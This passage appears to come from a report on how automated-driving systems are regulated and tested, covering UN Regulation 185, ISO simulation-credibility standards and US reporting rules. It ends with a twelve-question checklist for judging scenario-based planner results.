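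Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement of the regulation on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

Neither text sets a pass mark for a set of scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global text, a manufacturer must instead provide a safety management system, evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after launch. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The drafters preferred this to strict pass/fail tests, according to negotiation records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving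 systems* gives the standard as a competent and careful human driver. This is why models such as ReD matter to developers.

R185 puts more emphasis on coverage than earlier rules did. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. A manufacturer must explain how it selected scenarios and which metrics and targets it used to decide that they cover the operating domain reasonably well. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system itself, and assessors look at simulation, track and road results together. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and its claim that miles driven are not evidence goes further than the quoted paragraphs. Those paragraphs give no figure for sufficient coverage, so the manufacturer proposes one and the assessor judges it.

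A June 2026 proposal to amend the rules, also titled *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain. For a log-replay test, those limits should include how far the planner can stray from the recorded path before the replayed traffic becomes unrealistic. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, provided the tests stay within the toolchain's capabilities. Regulators are still discussing how to set credibility levels and safety margins for virtual tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. European Union rules on automated vehicles include criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains.

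In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), which describes how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. Its criteria include how often a scenario occurs, how critical it is and how complex it is. Stress-test sets tend to mix these properties together.

The newer document, ISO/PAS 34506, covers whether the simulator can be trusted. ISO (2026) published it on 7 October 2026 as a Publicly Available Specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: its performance, its development and its use in testing. The specification can support an application under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements.

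ISO's scope statement excludes validation of individual simulation models, such as those of sensors and vehicle dynamics, and assessment of the driving system. If that exclusion extends to traffic models, a simulator could qualify even though its replayed cars hit any car whose planner brakes early, and a tester would have to check the traffic separately.

US practice relies more on what happens after launch. The US delegation welcomed the draft global text in January 2026 and planned to publish it for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Companies must report automated-vehicle crashes to the federal government, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage, while most other companies publish little or none. Outsiders can therefore work out a crash rate for Waymo but have almost nothing to check other companies' simulation results against.

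### Judging a published result

These questions apply to any paper, company report or safety case that cites results on selected scenarios.

1. What pool did the scenarios come from, how large was it, and what rule picked them? Without the size of the pool, nobody can tell what share of driving the set represents.
2. Did any of the planners in the comparison help to select or edit the scenarios? If so, the ranking is biased against that planner.
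3. Is the ego vehicle one of the road users in the interaction, and does it have a decision to make?
4. How did the same planners do on a random sample? A gain on the hard set that comes with a loss on ordinary driving may make the road rate worse.
5. How many distinct scenarios are there? Put that number into √(p(1 − p)/n), whatever the number of runs. Unless the paper compares the planners scenario by scenario, treat a difference of less than about three of these errors as a tie.
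6. How does the recorded human path score in the same simulator?
7. What controls the other vehicles, and does the ranking hold when something else does?
8. Which collisions count as the planner's fault? Look for the total number of collisions too, and for some measure of severity.
9. If the scenarios are edited, did anyone check that a careful driver could have avoided each crash, and did the planner pass the unedited version?
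10. Which kinds of driving does the set leave out, and does the conclusion leave them out as well?
11. If the claim is that the planner drives better than people, which human or model of a human faced the same scenarios, and from the same starting position and speed?
12. Could an outsider repeat the test? That takes the list of scenarios, the scoring code and the simulator settings, including how far the planner can see.
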